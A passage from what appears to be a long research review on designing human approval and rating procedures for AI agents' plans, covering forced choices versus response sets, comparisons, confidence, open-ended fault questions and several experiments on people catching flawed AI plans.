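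The researchers then selected judges by various measures of agreement with people and measured how well they did two jobs. One job was filtering content, where the judge should allow or suppress the same outputs as people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of outputs that are toxic. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In one example from Guerdan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked only fourth under forced choice.

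The damage varied a lot between tasks. In an early version of the analysis, the usual agreement measure correctly identified the best judge for one of the sentence tasks. For the fluency of summaries, a forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the estimated share of fluent summaries was off by a further 28 percentage points. These models are now old, so the rankings are of little use for choosing a judge today. But the way the errors arise doesn't depend on the particular models, and a developer can check a newer judge by giving it both prompts.

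### What the experiments show about people

The human data in these experiments are partly simulated, because the original ratings were all forced choices and didn't show which answers the raters would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of values for β, based on those they had measured in the models, and assumed that β was the same for every item in a task.

The experiments show that models resolve doubtful cases differently. For the fluency task, β ranged from about 0.1 in one model to 0.53 in another. The experiments also show that forced choices would mislead developers if people's β were of similar size. Only a study of people could show how often real raters see two reasonable answers. That may be common for toxicity and rare for questions such as whether a summary gives the right date.

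Guerdan and colleagues estimate that such a study needs only about 100 pairs of ratings, each with one forced choice and one response set, to reconstruct the missing information reasonably well. This estimate comes from simulated human response sets, and real raters may vary more from item to item. A company that already has thousands of forced choices could ask a few raters to go back and tick every answer they consider reasonable.

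Nobody has properly measured how much work response sets are for raters either. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that they may be easier than forced choices for simple yes/no tasks, because the rater doesn't have to decide close calls. With many options they may be harder, since she has to consider each one. A rater who satisfices could also tick every option. Guerdan and colleagues argue that careless response sets can still rank automated judges correctly, because the carelessness affects the human ratings in every comparison equally. This may help a developer choose a judge, but it doesn't protect a person whose careless tick lets an agent delete her files.

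A cheaper remedy is to tell raters what to do when two answers seem reasonable. The company could add, "If you could defend either answer, choose 'toxic'." In the researchers' simulations, judges selected using one rating per item with such an instruction were as good as those selected using three ratings per item without it. An approval screen could similarly say, "If you can't decide, choose 'Don't run'." Such an instruction mainly shifts the rater's criterion, but it does lead raters to resolve doubt in the same direction.

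Disagreement between people is much better documented than indeterminacy within one person. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn in a large set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the turns. An automated judge did far better on the turns where people agreed. With a two-option format, it scored 0.93 when all five agreed and 0.755 when no answer had a majority. With a scale of several points, it scored 0.63 and 0.34. The higher scores don't necessarily mean the two-option format is better, since a random guess between two options is right half the time.

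The same pattern appears in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which used judgements from 2,296 annotators. Across all the examples, an automated judge's scores correlated at 0.305 with the average human score. Among the examples that people disagreed about most, the correlation fell as low as 0.103. Disagreement can come from carelessness, missing information or different values, and forced choices don't distinguish between these causes.

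### Ratings against comparisons

A rating scale lets a rater choose a middle value, but people use the numbers differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, and their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. If one rater's 3 is another's 4, a work's average score depends partly on who judged it.

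Comparisons avoid much of this problem. Suppose that a rater's score for output x is

score(x) = q(x) + b + e

where q(x) is the output's quality as raters generally see it, b is this rater's personal generosity and e is random error. If she scores outputs A and B, the difference between the scores is q(A) − q(B) plus error. Her generosity appears in both scores and cancels out.

The aesthetic judgements fit this account. The experts' individual rankings correlated more closely with the consensus when they compared pairs (0.777 to 0.923) than when they rated single items (0.714 to 0.870). The improvement is modest, and it may not carry over from experts judging aesthetics to non-experts reading an AI agent's plan. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since raters can share a mistake.

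Ratings and comparisons can also give conflicting results for the same AI answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal and colleagues collected both and counted the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. About 60% of the feedback could give contradictory preferences depending on the format. People judged the answers equal in 30.9% of comparisons and 40.8% of ratings.

Much of the 60% conflict between ratings and comparisons probably comes from ties rather than reversed preferences. A rater who slightly prefers one answer may well give both a 4. If a tie in one format and a preference in the other counts as a conflict, two unrelated sets of judgements with these shares of ties would conflict about 67% of the time, which is close to the observed 60%. When the ratings expressed a clear preference, however, the comparisons agreed with it more often than not.

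Some of the conflict would also arise if people answered the same question twice in the same format. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were, and later saw some of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point on a five-point scale. So a fifth to a third of the ratings changed while the format stayed the same, but 24 cases are too few for a precise estimate. An experiment on format should ideally ask each person some questions twice in the same format, to measure how much of the conflict is noise.

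These conflicts matter for training because a reward model trained on ratings may favour different answers from one trained on comparisons. They matter less for a single approval, where comparisons have a more basic problem.

### The better of two unacceptable plans

Suppose the agent offers the woman with the photo archive two plans. Plan A permanently deletes the smaller copies and emails the relatives a link that anybody can open. Plan B does the same and also posts the link on a public website. She prefers Plan A, as almost anyone would, but she may still not want the agent to carry it out.

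The cancellation that makes comparisons useful also causes this problem. Anything that raises or lowers both plans equally disappears from the difference, and that includes how bad they both are. Developers often turn comparisons into scores with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two plans. A wins about 73% of the time whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −8 and −9, so no number of comparisons between the two plans can show which pair of scores is right.

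Raters report that both options are poor when the form lets them. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators each compared the same 100 pairs of reasoning paths and could answer "A is better", "B is better", "both are equally good" or "both are equally bad". They chose "both are equally bad" for 30, 18 and 30 pairs. If they had been offered only A and B, they would have had to pick a winner for each of those pairs. The annotators also mostly agreed when using the four options. All three gave the same answer for 70 of the 100 pairs, and they gave three different answers for only 5.

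The share of bad pairs is weak evidence of how often AI systems produce two bad options. The reference labels for the 100 pairs were split exactly 30, 30, 20 and 20, which suggests that the researchers chose the pairs for a balanced mix. "Equally bad" also doesn't cover the woman's case, where both plans are unacceptable but one is clearly worse.

She needs an option to run neither plan. If "leave the archive alone" is on the list, choosing Plan A means she prefers it to doing nothing, which is close to approving it. In the formula, the designer sets the score of doing nothing to zero, so any plan with a score above zero is better than doing nothing. But the list must contain the real alternatives, because she might prefer Plan A to leaving the archive in its present mess and still refuse it if she knew the agent could use a holding folder.

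Designers can instead ask the user to compare the plans first and then approve or reject the winner. This keeps the advantage of comparison, since a second plan can help her notice something the first one lacks. But a terrible Plan B may make Plan A look better than it is, and after picking A, she may feel she has already decided. A cautious designer would test both orders.

### Layout and order

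The way a form arranges the same answers on the screen can change which ones people choose. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning annotators to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The versions differed in the layout or order of the questions. The researchers trained a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each version, and tested every copy on labels set aside from each of the five versions.

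The share of posts that annotators labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. The trained models also differed in their performance, their predictions, and how quickly they improved with more labels. Because the assignment was random, differences in the annotators' backgrounds can't easily explain this.

The result shows that labels depend partly on the form used to collect them, and not only on the posts. If developers train and test a model on labels from the same version of a form, they may never notice the form's effect. Even a layout that looks neutral can affect the labels. However, labelling posts differs from approving plans, and an approval screen usually has fewer questions that could influence one another.

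The simplest precaution against order effects in comparisons is to swap the order for half of the raters. Suppose 70% of people choose Plan A when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second. Then coming first rather than second raises Plan A's share by 20 percentage points, and the average of 60% is a fairer estimate of its support. When one person approves one plan, there is only one judgment and nothing to average, so the designer has to find out beforehand how much order matters.

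### "Unsure", ties and confidence

With an "unsure" option, raters don't have to invent a preference. On an approval screen, it could also pause the plan and pass it to somebody who knows more. But choosing "unsure" takes no more effort than an automatic yes, and in Krosnick's theory, "don't know" is another way to satisfice.

Studies differ on whether ties in comparisons reflect indecision or real similarity. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. This suggests that some of them declined to make distinctions that their colleagues could see. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators compared mathematical proofs on five dimensions, such as conciseness. Both independently recorded a tie when two proofs were similar on a dimension, so ties mostly reflected similarity rather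 than indecision.

The second result suggests a way to tell useful ties from ones chosen to save effort. If two raters each choose a tie for 20% of pairs at random, they will both choose a tie on only about 4% of pairs. If their ties depend on the pairs, they will coincide much more often. The same check works for "unsure", although two raters can also both be unsure because the screen left out information they needed.

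A designer can also include a few items with an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included some pairs of identical responses to test whether raters would recognise that they were the same. For the archive, one test plan might delete every photograph and another might only rename a folder. A rater who is unsure about both is probably not reading the plans.

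Asking for confidence keeps more information than a single "unsure" button. Imagine the rater from the earlier example, who rejected 10 of 20 flawed plans and 8 of 80 sound ones. Now she can also state whether each decision is definite or probable, and the invented results are as follows:

| Her answer | Flawed plans | Sound plans | H if this answer and those above count as rejections | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
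| Definitely reject | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.29 |
| Probably reject | 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Probably approve | 7 | 24 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Definitely approve | 3 | 48 | | | |

Confidence reports let the designer choose the criterion afterwards, but they don't make her any better at recognising bad plans, so her sensitivity is practically the same wherever the designer draws the line. If a plan runs at once only when she answers "definitely approve", she stops 17 of the 20 flawed plans instead of 10, but delays 32 sound ones instead of 8. A second person could review the 31 plans she rated "probably approve". About 23% of these are flawed, compared with 6% of those she rated "definitely approve", so a second review is more likely to find a flaw among them.

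This only works if her confidence varies with the plans. A tired rater can choose "probably approve" every time, just as she could choose "unsure" or "yes". Confidence is also a rating, and people who differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale will probably differ in how readily they say they are certain. One person's "definitely" may be as reliable as another's "probably". The designer should therefore test each rater on plans with known faults before letting plans skip the second look because that rater gave a confident yes.

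## Asking for reasons and faults instead of a verdict

A designer can learn more from an open question than from a yes-or-no question. If the woman with the photo archive has to write down what could go wrong, she will find it harder to answer without reading the plan. But people can satisfice on open questions too, and how they do it depends on what they are asked for.

### Four open questions about one plan

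The most direct open question is "What could go wrong if the agent carries out this plan?", which nobody can answer with an automatic yes. It also works against the habit that Krosnick describes, because the person judging the plan has to begin with reasons against it instead of reasons for it. But they can still write "nothing", or a worry that fits every plan, such as "it might delete something important". Because the question implies that something is wrong, a conscientious person may also come up with faults in a sound plan.

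The screen could instead ask her to decide first and then explain why. This discourages her from clicking at random, at least if she expects somebody to read the explanation, but she can still invent one. Suppose she approves the plan because she wants to go to bed, and then writes, "It removes duplicates and saves space." This is true and sounds sensible, but it played no part in her decision, though she might believe it did. Asking for the reason before the verdict helps only if she hasn't already made up her mind. It probably helps more to ask for something she can't easily take from the plan's summary, such as what she saw when she compared one picture with its larger copy.

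A designer can also ask the user a question before the agent shows its plan, such as "How would you want this archive tidied?" The user might write, "Delete exact copies only, keep anything with a caption, and don't share it outside the family." She can't copy the agent's answer before seeing it, and she has no decision to justify yet. When the plan appears, she is more likely to notice if it ignores captions. However, she could write "whatever you think is best", or forget her requirements once she sees a polished plan. She also can't list requirements she doesn't know about, such as the right permissions for a shared link.

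Another option is to ask what the plan takes for granted. This plan assumes that the larger of two copies is always better. The steps may still look sensible and follow from one another if that is false, so asking about assumptions makes it harder to approve a plan merely because it is well organised. But she can still name a harmless assumption, such as that the family wants a tidy archive, or name the dangerous one and not check it.

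### Making raters quote their evidence

Some of the best evidence that requiring people to give reasons can improve their judgement comes from outside AI research. For *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to particular searches. In one version of the task, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the other, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. Five workers judged each page in each version, and the researchers compared the ratings with existing expert judgements.

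When the researchers reduced the scale to relevant or not relevant, a single worker was right 65% of the time without giving a quotation and 80% of the time when giving one. The majority verdict of five workers was right 84% of the time without quotations and 92% with them. The researchers didn't use the quotations to calculate these figures, so the benefit didn't depend on anyone reading them. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to find a quotation makes people think more carefully. The requirement may also make cheating pointless, because finding a plausible quotation for a random rating takes about as much work as judging the page honestly.

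Quotations can also expose slips. In a pilot study, one worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then quoted a passage inviting readers to adopt a rescue dog. A second worker read the quotation and corrected the rating.

But a quotation can't support every verdict equally well. One sentence about dogs can show that a page is relevant, but a worker can't show that a page is irrelevant by quoting one sentence, because the rest may still be about dogs. The woman has a similar problem when she approves a plan, because pointing to one good step doesn't show that the plan is safe. She can justify a refusal by pointing to one bad step, but if she had to give a reason only when she refused, refusing would take more work than approving. Kutlu and colleagues required a quotation for both verdicts partly because workers might otherwise have preferred the one that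 needed none.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because workers could avoid or abandon the version that asked for quotations. Kutlu and colleagues paid five cents for either version and acknowledge that this may have affected who did the work and how fast. If careless workers left, accuracy would rise even if asking for quotations made nobody more careful. In the part of the data that the researchers could still analyse, experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both versions, and accuracy was higher among both experienced and inexperienced workers when they were asked for quotations, which is some evidence against this explanation.

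Asking for reasons doesn't always help. Kutlu and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues asked people to justify image labels in their own words, and that this alone didn't raise accuracy. In *ER-Test* (2022), people who gave both a label and an explanation agreed with one another about as much as people who gave only a label. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.70 with explanations and 0.74 without. But the researchers had already removed people who submitted low-effort answers, and a required explanation might have helped those people most.

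Reasons may help more when somebody challenges them, which doesn't happen when a person reviews an approval screen alone. In *Cicero* (2018), workers debated their reasoning with each other in real time. On a task that involved identifying relationships described in text, this raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that used arguments.

### An experiment on AI plans

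A cognitive forcing function is a part of a procedure or screen that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI recommendations more than simply showing people an explanation did. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. People also tended to like and trust a system less when it made them perform better.

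Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI execution plans, the steps an AI system proposes to take. In an online experiment in mid-2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States each reviewed plans for five writing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the plans and a draft based on each one. The researchers had planted a fault in three of the plans, and each draft followed its plan, including any fault.

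| Task | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Announce three improvements at a library | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | One step emphasises the praise, although many reviews are negative |
| Write a persuasive essay on a policy issue | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | An essential step is missing |
| Summarise a news article | Some steps are irrelevant |

Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how close to ready they were, from 1 (not ready at all) to 5 (completely ready), or chose "I don't know". What happened next depended on their group:

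- **No prompt (60 people).** They clicked "Proceed".
- **Assumptions (45 people).** They selected at least one step and said what the AI had assumed there, by ticking options that GPT-4o had written or by typing their own.
- **What-if (50 people).** They picked the most critical step and wrote a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

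Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote the feedback needed to improve the plan or draft. They could write "No feedback", but the researchers offered a bonus for good feedback.

The researchers scored this feedback by hand. They counted it as accurate if it identified the planted fault in a flawed plan or claimed no fault in a sound one. Ghosh and colleagues call accepting flawed work "overreliance" and rejecting sound work "underreliance", so the rate of overreliance is 1 − H and the rate of underreliance is F. This scoring is easy to apply, but it can be unfair, because a reader who spotted a real but unplanted weakness in the essay would probably have lost a point.

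The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and showed the least overreliance, while the what-if group did worst on both. Both differences were statistically significant. For overreliance, the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But the assumptions group didn't differ significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", and no group differed significantly from any other in underreliance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt than for adding a prompt at all.

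The study could also have missed a real benefit. With groups of 45 and 60 people judging three flawed plans each, detection rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, even if each person's three answers were independent.

All four groups reported a similar overall workload. The group that had both prompts found them the most helpful but didn't do significantly better than the other groups. So users' opinions of how helpful a prompt was are a poor measure of whether it improved their performance.

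Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the prompts might work. Five of them concentrated on the draft instead of the plan. The prompts led people back to plan steps and source material they had skipped. One person skimmed the report on the app and didn't know how to start checking it. After the assumptions prompt, this person noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that wasn't in the material.

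### Did the ratings and the written feedback agree?

Ghosh and colleagues used the readiness ratings to count how many people changed their answer after the prompt, in either direction. They don't report how often a person's rating matched that person's own feedback. The assumptions group changed its ratings most often and gave the most accurate feedback. The what-if group changed its ratings more often than the group without a prompt but gave less accurate feedback, though neither difference was significant.

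A changed rating is hard to interpret, because someone can go from 5 to 4 without finding the fault. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that changes of opinion aren't enough to show that a prompt works. The higher rate of change in the assumptions group was also no longer significant after they accounted for differences between individuals.

An appendix seems to contradict the result for written feedback. After adjustment for participants' attitudes and the tasks, accuracy in the appendix is 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. This is exactly the reverse of the order in the main text. Accuracy is also higher for flawed plans than for sound ones, again the reverse of the main text. The appendix may present error rates as accuracy. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% without a prompt,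 which would make the prompt look better than it does in the main analysis. But the appendix also gives two conflicting significance tests for these two groups (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33), so the raw data would be needed to settle the matter.

The unequal group sizes raise another doubt. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn, which should have made the groups almost equal in size at the start, and they attribute the differences to people leaving. If impatient people left the assumptions group, those who stayed would look more careful. But 59 people finished with both prompts, which was more work, so impatience probably doesn't fully explain the differences in size.

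Even if the main result holds, it doesn't show that open questions are better than closed ones, because every group wrote open feedback. In fact, the more successful prompt let people answer by ticking boxes. Perhaps it is easier to examine what a step takes for granted than to imagine what follows if the step fails. The listed assumptions may also have given people ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. Giving one group the list and another an empty box would separate these explanations.

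There is less evidence about asking people first what they expect. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners had to reason step by step before an AI revealed its code, which kept them engaged. But those learners were trying to improve their programming, so the finding may not apply to the woman with the archive, who only wants her photographs tidied.

### What open answers cost

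With practice, giving a reason may take hardly any extra time. In the study by Kutlu and colleagues, workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds per page when they had to find a quotation and 27 when they didn't, but they took longer to get up to speed when quotations were required. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, labeling took twice as long when people also marked the words that supported the label. Someone who approves one plan a month won't get much practice, and someone who has to approve an agent's plans dozens of times a day may resent even a few extra seconds.

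Somebody also has to grade the answers. Ghosh and colleagues had two people code a sample of participants' comments on how the prompts had affected their thinking. The coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for one kind of reasoning but only 0.63 for another. The main results depended on participants' feedback on the plans, but the researchers report no kappa for that feedback.

A computer can do some of this work if the reasons are quotations. Kutlu and colleagues discarded judgements whose quotations had little in common with other workers' quotations from the same page, and the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 92% to 96%. But the same kind of filtering had lowered accuracy on another large set of judgements in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018). Filtering would also discard the answer of someone who quotes an unusual passage because she noticed a problem that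 everyone else missed.

Usually nobody grades a person's answer on an approval screen before the agent starts work. Without grading, an open question can help only by making the person think. The results for ungraded quotations suggest that it can help this way.

Graders may also confuse good writing with good judgement. "It'll wreck the captions" is a better answer than an elegant paragraph about the importance of family memories, but a hurried grader might prefer the paragraph. Originality is a poor guide too. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), workers justified their ratings of statements about COVID-19, and 54% of the justifications contained text copied from the web page they had chosen as evidence. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) analysed similar justifications and found slightly fewer errors when workers had copied from the page. It is fairer to grade only whether the answer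 identifies the fault, and to accept a few misspelt words as a full answer.

The rater might also get an AI to write her answer. She can paste the plan into a chatbot, ask for three possible faults and copy them onto the form. The answer may be excellent, but it reflects the chatbot's judgement instead of hers. If the same model wrote the plan, it may miss the same faults again. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that AI-written rationales can sway how plausible people find an answer, so even asking for help with the wording could change her mind. Requiring a quotation doesn't solve this, because a chatbot can find quotations too. A question about something only she knows, such as which relative restored a picture, is harder to delegate.

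### How to test the two formats directly

None of these experiments gave non-experts the same AI outputs in both yes-or-no and open form. A direct test would randomly assign people to groups that see the same plans and answer different questions:

| Group | Before the decision | Decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Reads the plan | Approves or refuses | |
| Faults first | Reads the plan and lists what could go wrong | Approves or refuses | |
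| Reason afterwards | Reads the plan | Approves or refuses | Explains why |

Every group makes a decision, so the researchers can compare approvals without guessing whether a list of worries amounts to a refusal. If only the faults-first group does better than the verdict-only group, looking for faults before deciding is probably what helps. If the reason-afterwards group does just as well, people may only need to know that they will have to explain themselves.

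The researchers would write two versions of each plan, one sound and one with a single planted fault, and show each participant one of them at random. They should plant each kind of fault (a wrong step, a missing step or an unnecessary step) in several different tasks. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, each flawed task had a different kind of fault, so we can't tell whether a missing step is harder to notice or the task about council minutes was less interesting. Specialists should also check the sound versions for unintended faults.

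All groups need the same total time per plan, say four minutes. Otherwise, the open question might help only because people spend longer on the plan. The time limit can also affect the results. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites earlier findings that asking for a justification and limiting the time can both improve relevance judgements. An equal limit also puts the faults-first group at a disadvantage, because writing leaves less time for reading. A second round would show whether the open question helps when people have no time limit, as is usually the case on a real approval screen.

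The researchers would then calculate the detection and false alarm rates from the decisions. In these invented results, asking for faults first raises detection in two different ways:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Faults first, if people become more suspicious | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Faults first, if people become more discerning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

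People catch 70% of the flawed plans in both faults-first examples. In the first, they have mostly just become more willing to reject plans, and a designer could perhaps get the same result more easily with a stern warning. They become much better at telling flawed plans from sound ones only in the second example.

Two graders who don't know which plans are flawed should score the lists separately from the decisions. Some people will write down the planted fault and then approve the plan anyway. They need help weighing the danger, while people who never mention the fault need help finding it. Others will refuse a flawed plan for a reason unrelated to the fault, which counts as a detection in H even though they were right by luck.

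To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in H from 0.5 to 0.6, the researchers would need about 385 independent judgements of flawed plans in each group. If each person judges five flawed plans, one person's answers aren't independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all five. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the researchers would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many judgements. That means about 140 people per group, compared with 77 if the answers were independent.

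The researchers should also report how many people quit each group. As a cautious check, they can assume that everyone who quit the faults-first group would have judged every remaining plan wrongly. If that group still does better, dropout can't explain the result.

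## Judging a plan before it is carried out

If an agent has made a slideshow from the photo archive, the woman can watch it and see whether Grandmother is missing. A plan for the slideshow only lists what the agent intends to do, so she has to work out what each step will produce and judge the slideshow from that.

### Four checks on a short plan

In gripper problems, a standard test for planning software, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. It can move to another room, pick up a ball or drop one. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act, and effects, which are the facts the action changes. For example, the robot can pick up a ball only if they are in the same room and one of its grippers is empty. Afterwards, that gripper is full.

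Suppose the robot starts in room 1 with both grippers empty. Balls A and B are in room 1 and ball C is in room 2. The goal is to have all three in room 3, and a planner proposes this:

| Step | Robot's room afterwards | Left gripper | Right gripper | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up A with the left gripper | 1 | A | Empty | Yes |
| 2. Pick up B with the right gripper | 1 | A | B | Yes |
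| 3. Move to room 2 | 2 | A | B | Yes |
| 4. Pick up C with the left gripper | 2 | A | B | No, the left gripper is full |
| 5. Move to room 3 and drop A, B and C | 3 | Empty | Empty | No, the robot never had C |

The rater has to check that each step is possible. Step 4 isn't, because the left gripper is still full from step 1, but she will only notice this if she keeps track of the state from step to step. Step 4 looks fine by itself because the robot and ball C are both in room 2. Someone who skips to the last line will see three balls in room 3, as requested, and approve the plan.

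She also has to compare the plan's end state with the goal. Suppose the planner repairs step 4 by having the robot drop A in room 2 before it picks up C. Every step up to the move is now possible, but A stays in room 2. In a plan that works, the robot delivers A and B first and then goes back for C.

Planning software makes these three checks with a simple rule. If s(t) is the set of facts that are true after step t, then

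s(t) = s(t − 1) − the facts that step t removes + the facts that step t adds

The plan works if, for every step t, the set of facts true just before it, s(t − 1), contains all of the step's preconditions, and the final set contains everything in the goal. The example plan fails because "the left gripper is empty" is a precondition of step 4, but step 1 removes that fact and steps 2 and 3 don't restore it.

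The last check is for side effects. If someone wants a fourth ball to stay in room 1 but the goal doesn't mention it, a plan that moves the ball can pass all the other checks. In the toy world, a careful reader can at least find every change, because each action's definition lists all its effects. An action like "delete the smaller copy" has no such list, and it may also delete a caption.

A computer can check a gripper plan almost instantly, but a person easily loses track. If she has a 95% chance of updating the state correctly at each step, and her mistakes are independent, she has about a 60% chance of getting through 10 steps without a mistake and about a 21% chance of getting through 30. Not every mistake changes her verdict, but a longer plan gives her more chances to make one that does.

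### Accepting and rejecting robot plans

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 online participants to accept or reject gripper plans. (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who ran the restaurant experiment, are a different group.) Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners and could earn a bonus for correct decisions. One planner, Fast Downward, was a conventional search program that always found a correct plan. The other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of those planners' plans to be correct.

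| Planner | What people saw before deciding | Mean correct decisions out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | The plan | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | The plan | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | The plan, whether it was correct, and why | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with refinement | The plan, then a version that GPT-4o had rewritten from a step they chose | 1.38 |

The researchers compared each of the other planners with plain GPT-4o using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which suit pairs of scores from the same person. The difference was significant for explanations (p = 0.020) but not for the search program (p = 0.071) or refinement (p = 0.285).

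A typical explanation said that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved one of the balls. People decided after reading this, so anyone who simply believed it would have scored 2. With plain GPT-4o, they decided before they learned whether the plan was correct. The result for explanations therefore doesn't show that they help people judge a plan for themselves. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that an AI writes, which may be wrong.

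Even with the explanations, people averaged less than 2 out of 2, which is surprising because the screen had given them the answer. The reported averages are only possible if the analysis covered 29 people, not 30. If so, they got 7 of 58 decisions wrong with the explanations. They may have misread the answer, distrusted it or clicked carelessly.

The search program's score is also hard to interpret, because both of its plans were correct. Someone who accepted every plan without reading it would score 2 with the search program and 1 with plain GPT-4o. People wrongly rejected the search program's plans 7 times out of 58, a false alarm rate of about 0.12, but correct plans can't be used to measure how often people catch flawed ones. If people also rejected 12% of GPT-4o's correct plans, they must have caught about 64% of its flawed ones to average 1.52. That gives a d' of about 1.5, so people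 could probably tell good plans from bad ones to some extent, but the estimate rests on only 29 flawed plans and assumes the false alarm rate was the same for both systems.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people trusted the refined plans too readily because they assumed that a chance to revise a plan would correct it. Average trust after refinement was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for plain GPT-4o, but this difference wasn't significant either. The paper reports a Z value of −4.31 with p = 0.071, but that Z value would normally mean a p far below 0.001, so the p-values need to be checked against the raw data.

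Even a plan that passes every check may not be the best one. One ten-step plan in the paper's appendix works, but the robot could save a step by collecting a ball from room 3 on its way to room 2. An approver can easily miss such an improvement, because nothing in the plan is wrong.

### Plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used six familiar tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. The plans for the first three tasks were flawed, and the other three were sound.

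The 248 online participants were in four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action while the agent worked, one could do both, and one could do neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome, and recorded whether the execution was correct.

People trusted sound plans in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the task and group, but distrusted flawed plans in only 3% to 27%. Someone who trusted every plan would score 100% on the sound plans and 0% on the flawed ones, so high scores on sound plans alone don't show that people could judge quality. The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all saw the same ones, so their detection and false alarm rates can be calculated. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their d',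 a measure of how well they told the two apart, was practically zero.

The flaws were hard to recognise. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan listed both transactions under one main step. But the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial explained this rule, but applying it meant thinking about how the software worked instead of about the transactions. The last step of the repair plan was to notify the user of the reservation number, which sounds harmless. But the agent had no action for this, and in the run printed in the appendix it sent the repair request a second time.

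The measure of trust is also partly unfair, because the researchers asked about the outcome but scored the answer by the quality of the plan. When nobody intervened, the credit card task ended correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so trusting it was often reasonable. The Japan trip task had a sound plan but ended correctly only 6% of the time, because the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

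Editing raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people's edits lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. Some decline was inevitable because these plans already had the top rating. For the alarms, though, editing also lowered the success rate, from 89% to 95% with the original plan to only 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

Checking actions during execution gave mixed results. Among people who could also edit the plan, it raised the success rate in four of the six tasks. Among those who couldn't, it helped only with the trip task and slightly lowered success in four others. The researchers left out cases where editing had made the plan worse, and only the improvement in the trip task was significant. Success in that task rose from about 5% to 23% because people could see which itinerary the agent had chosen, which the original plan didn't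 show.

### When an AI explains the plan

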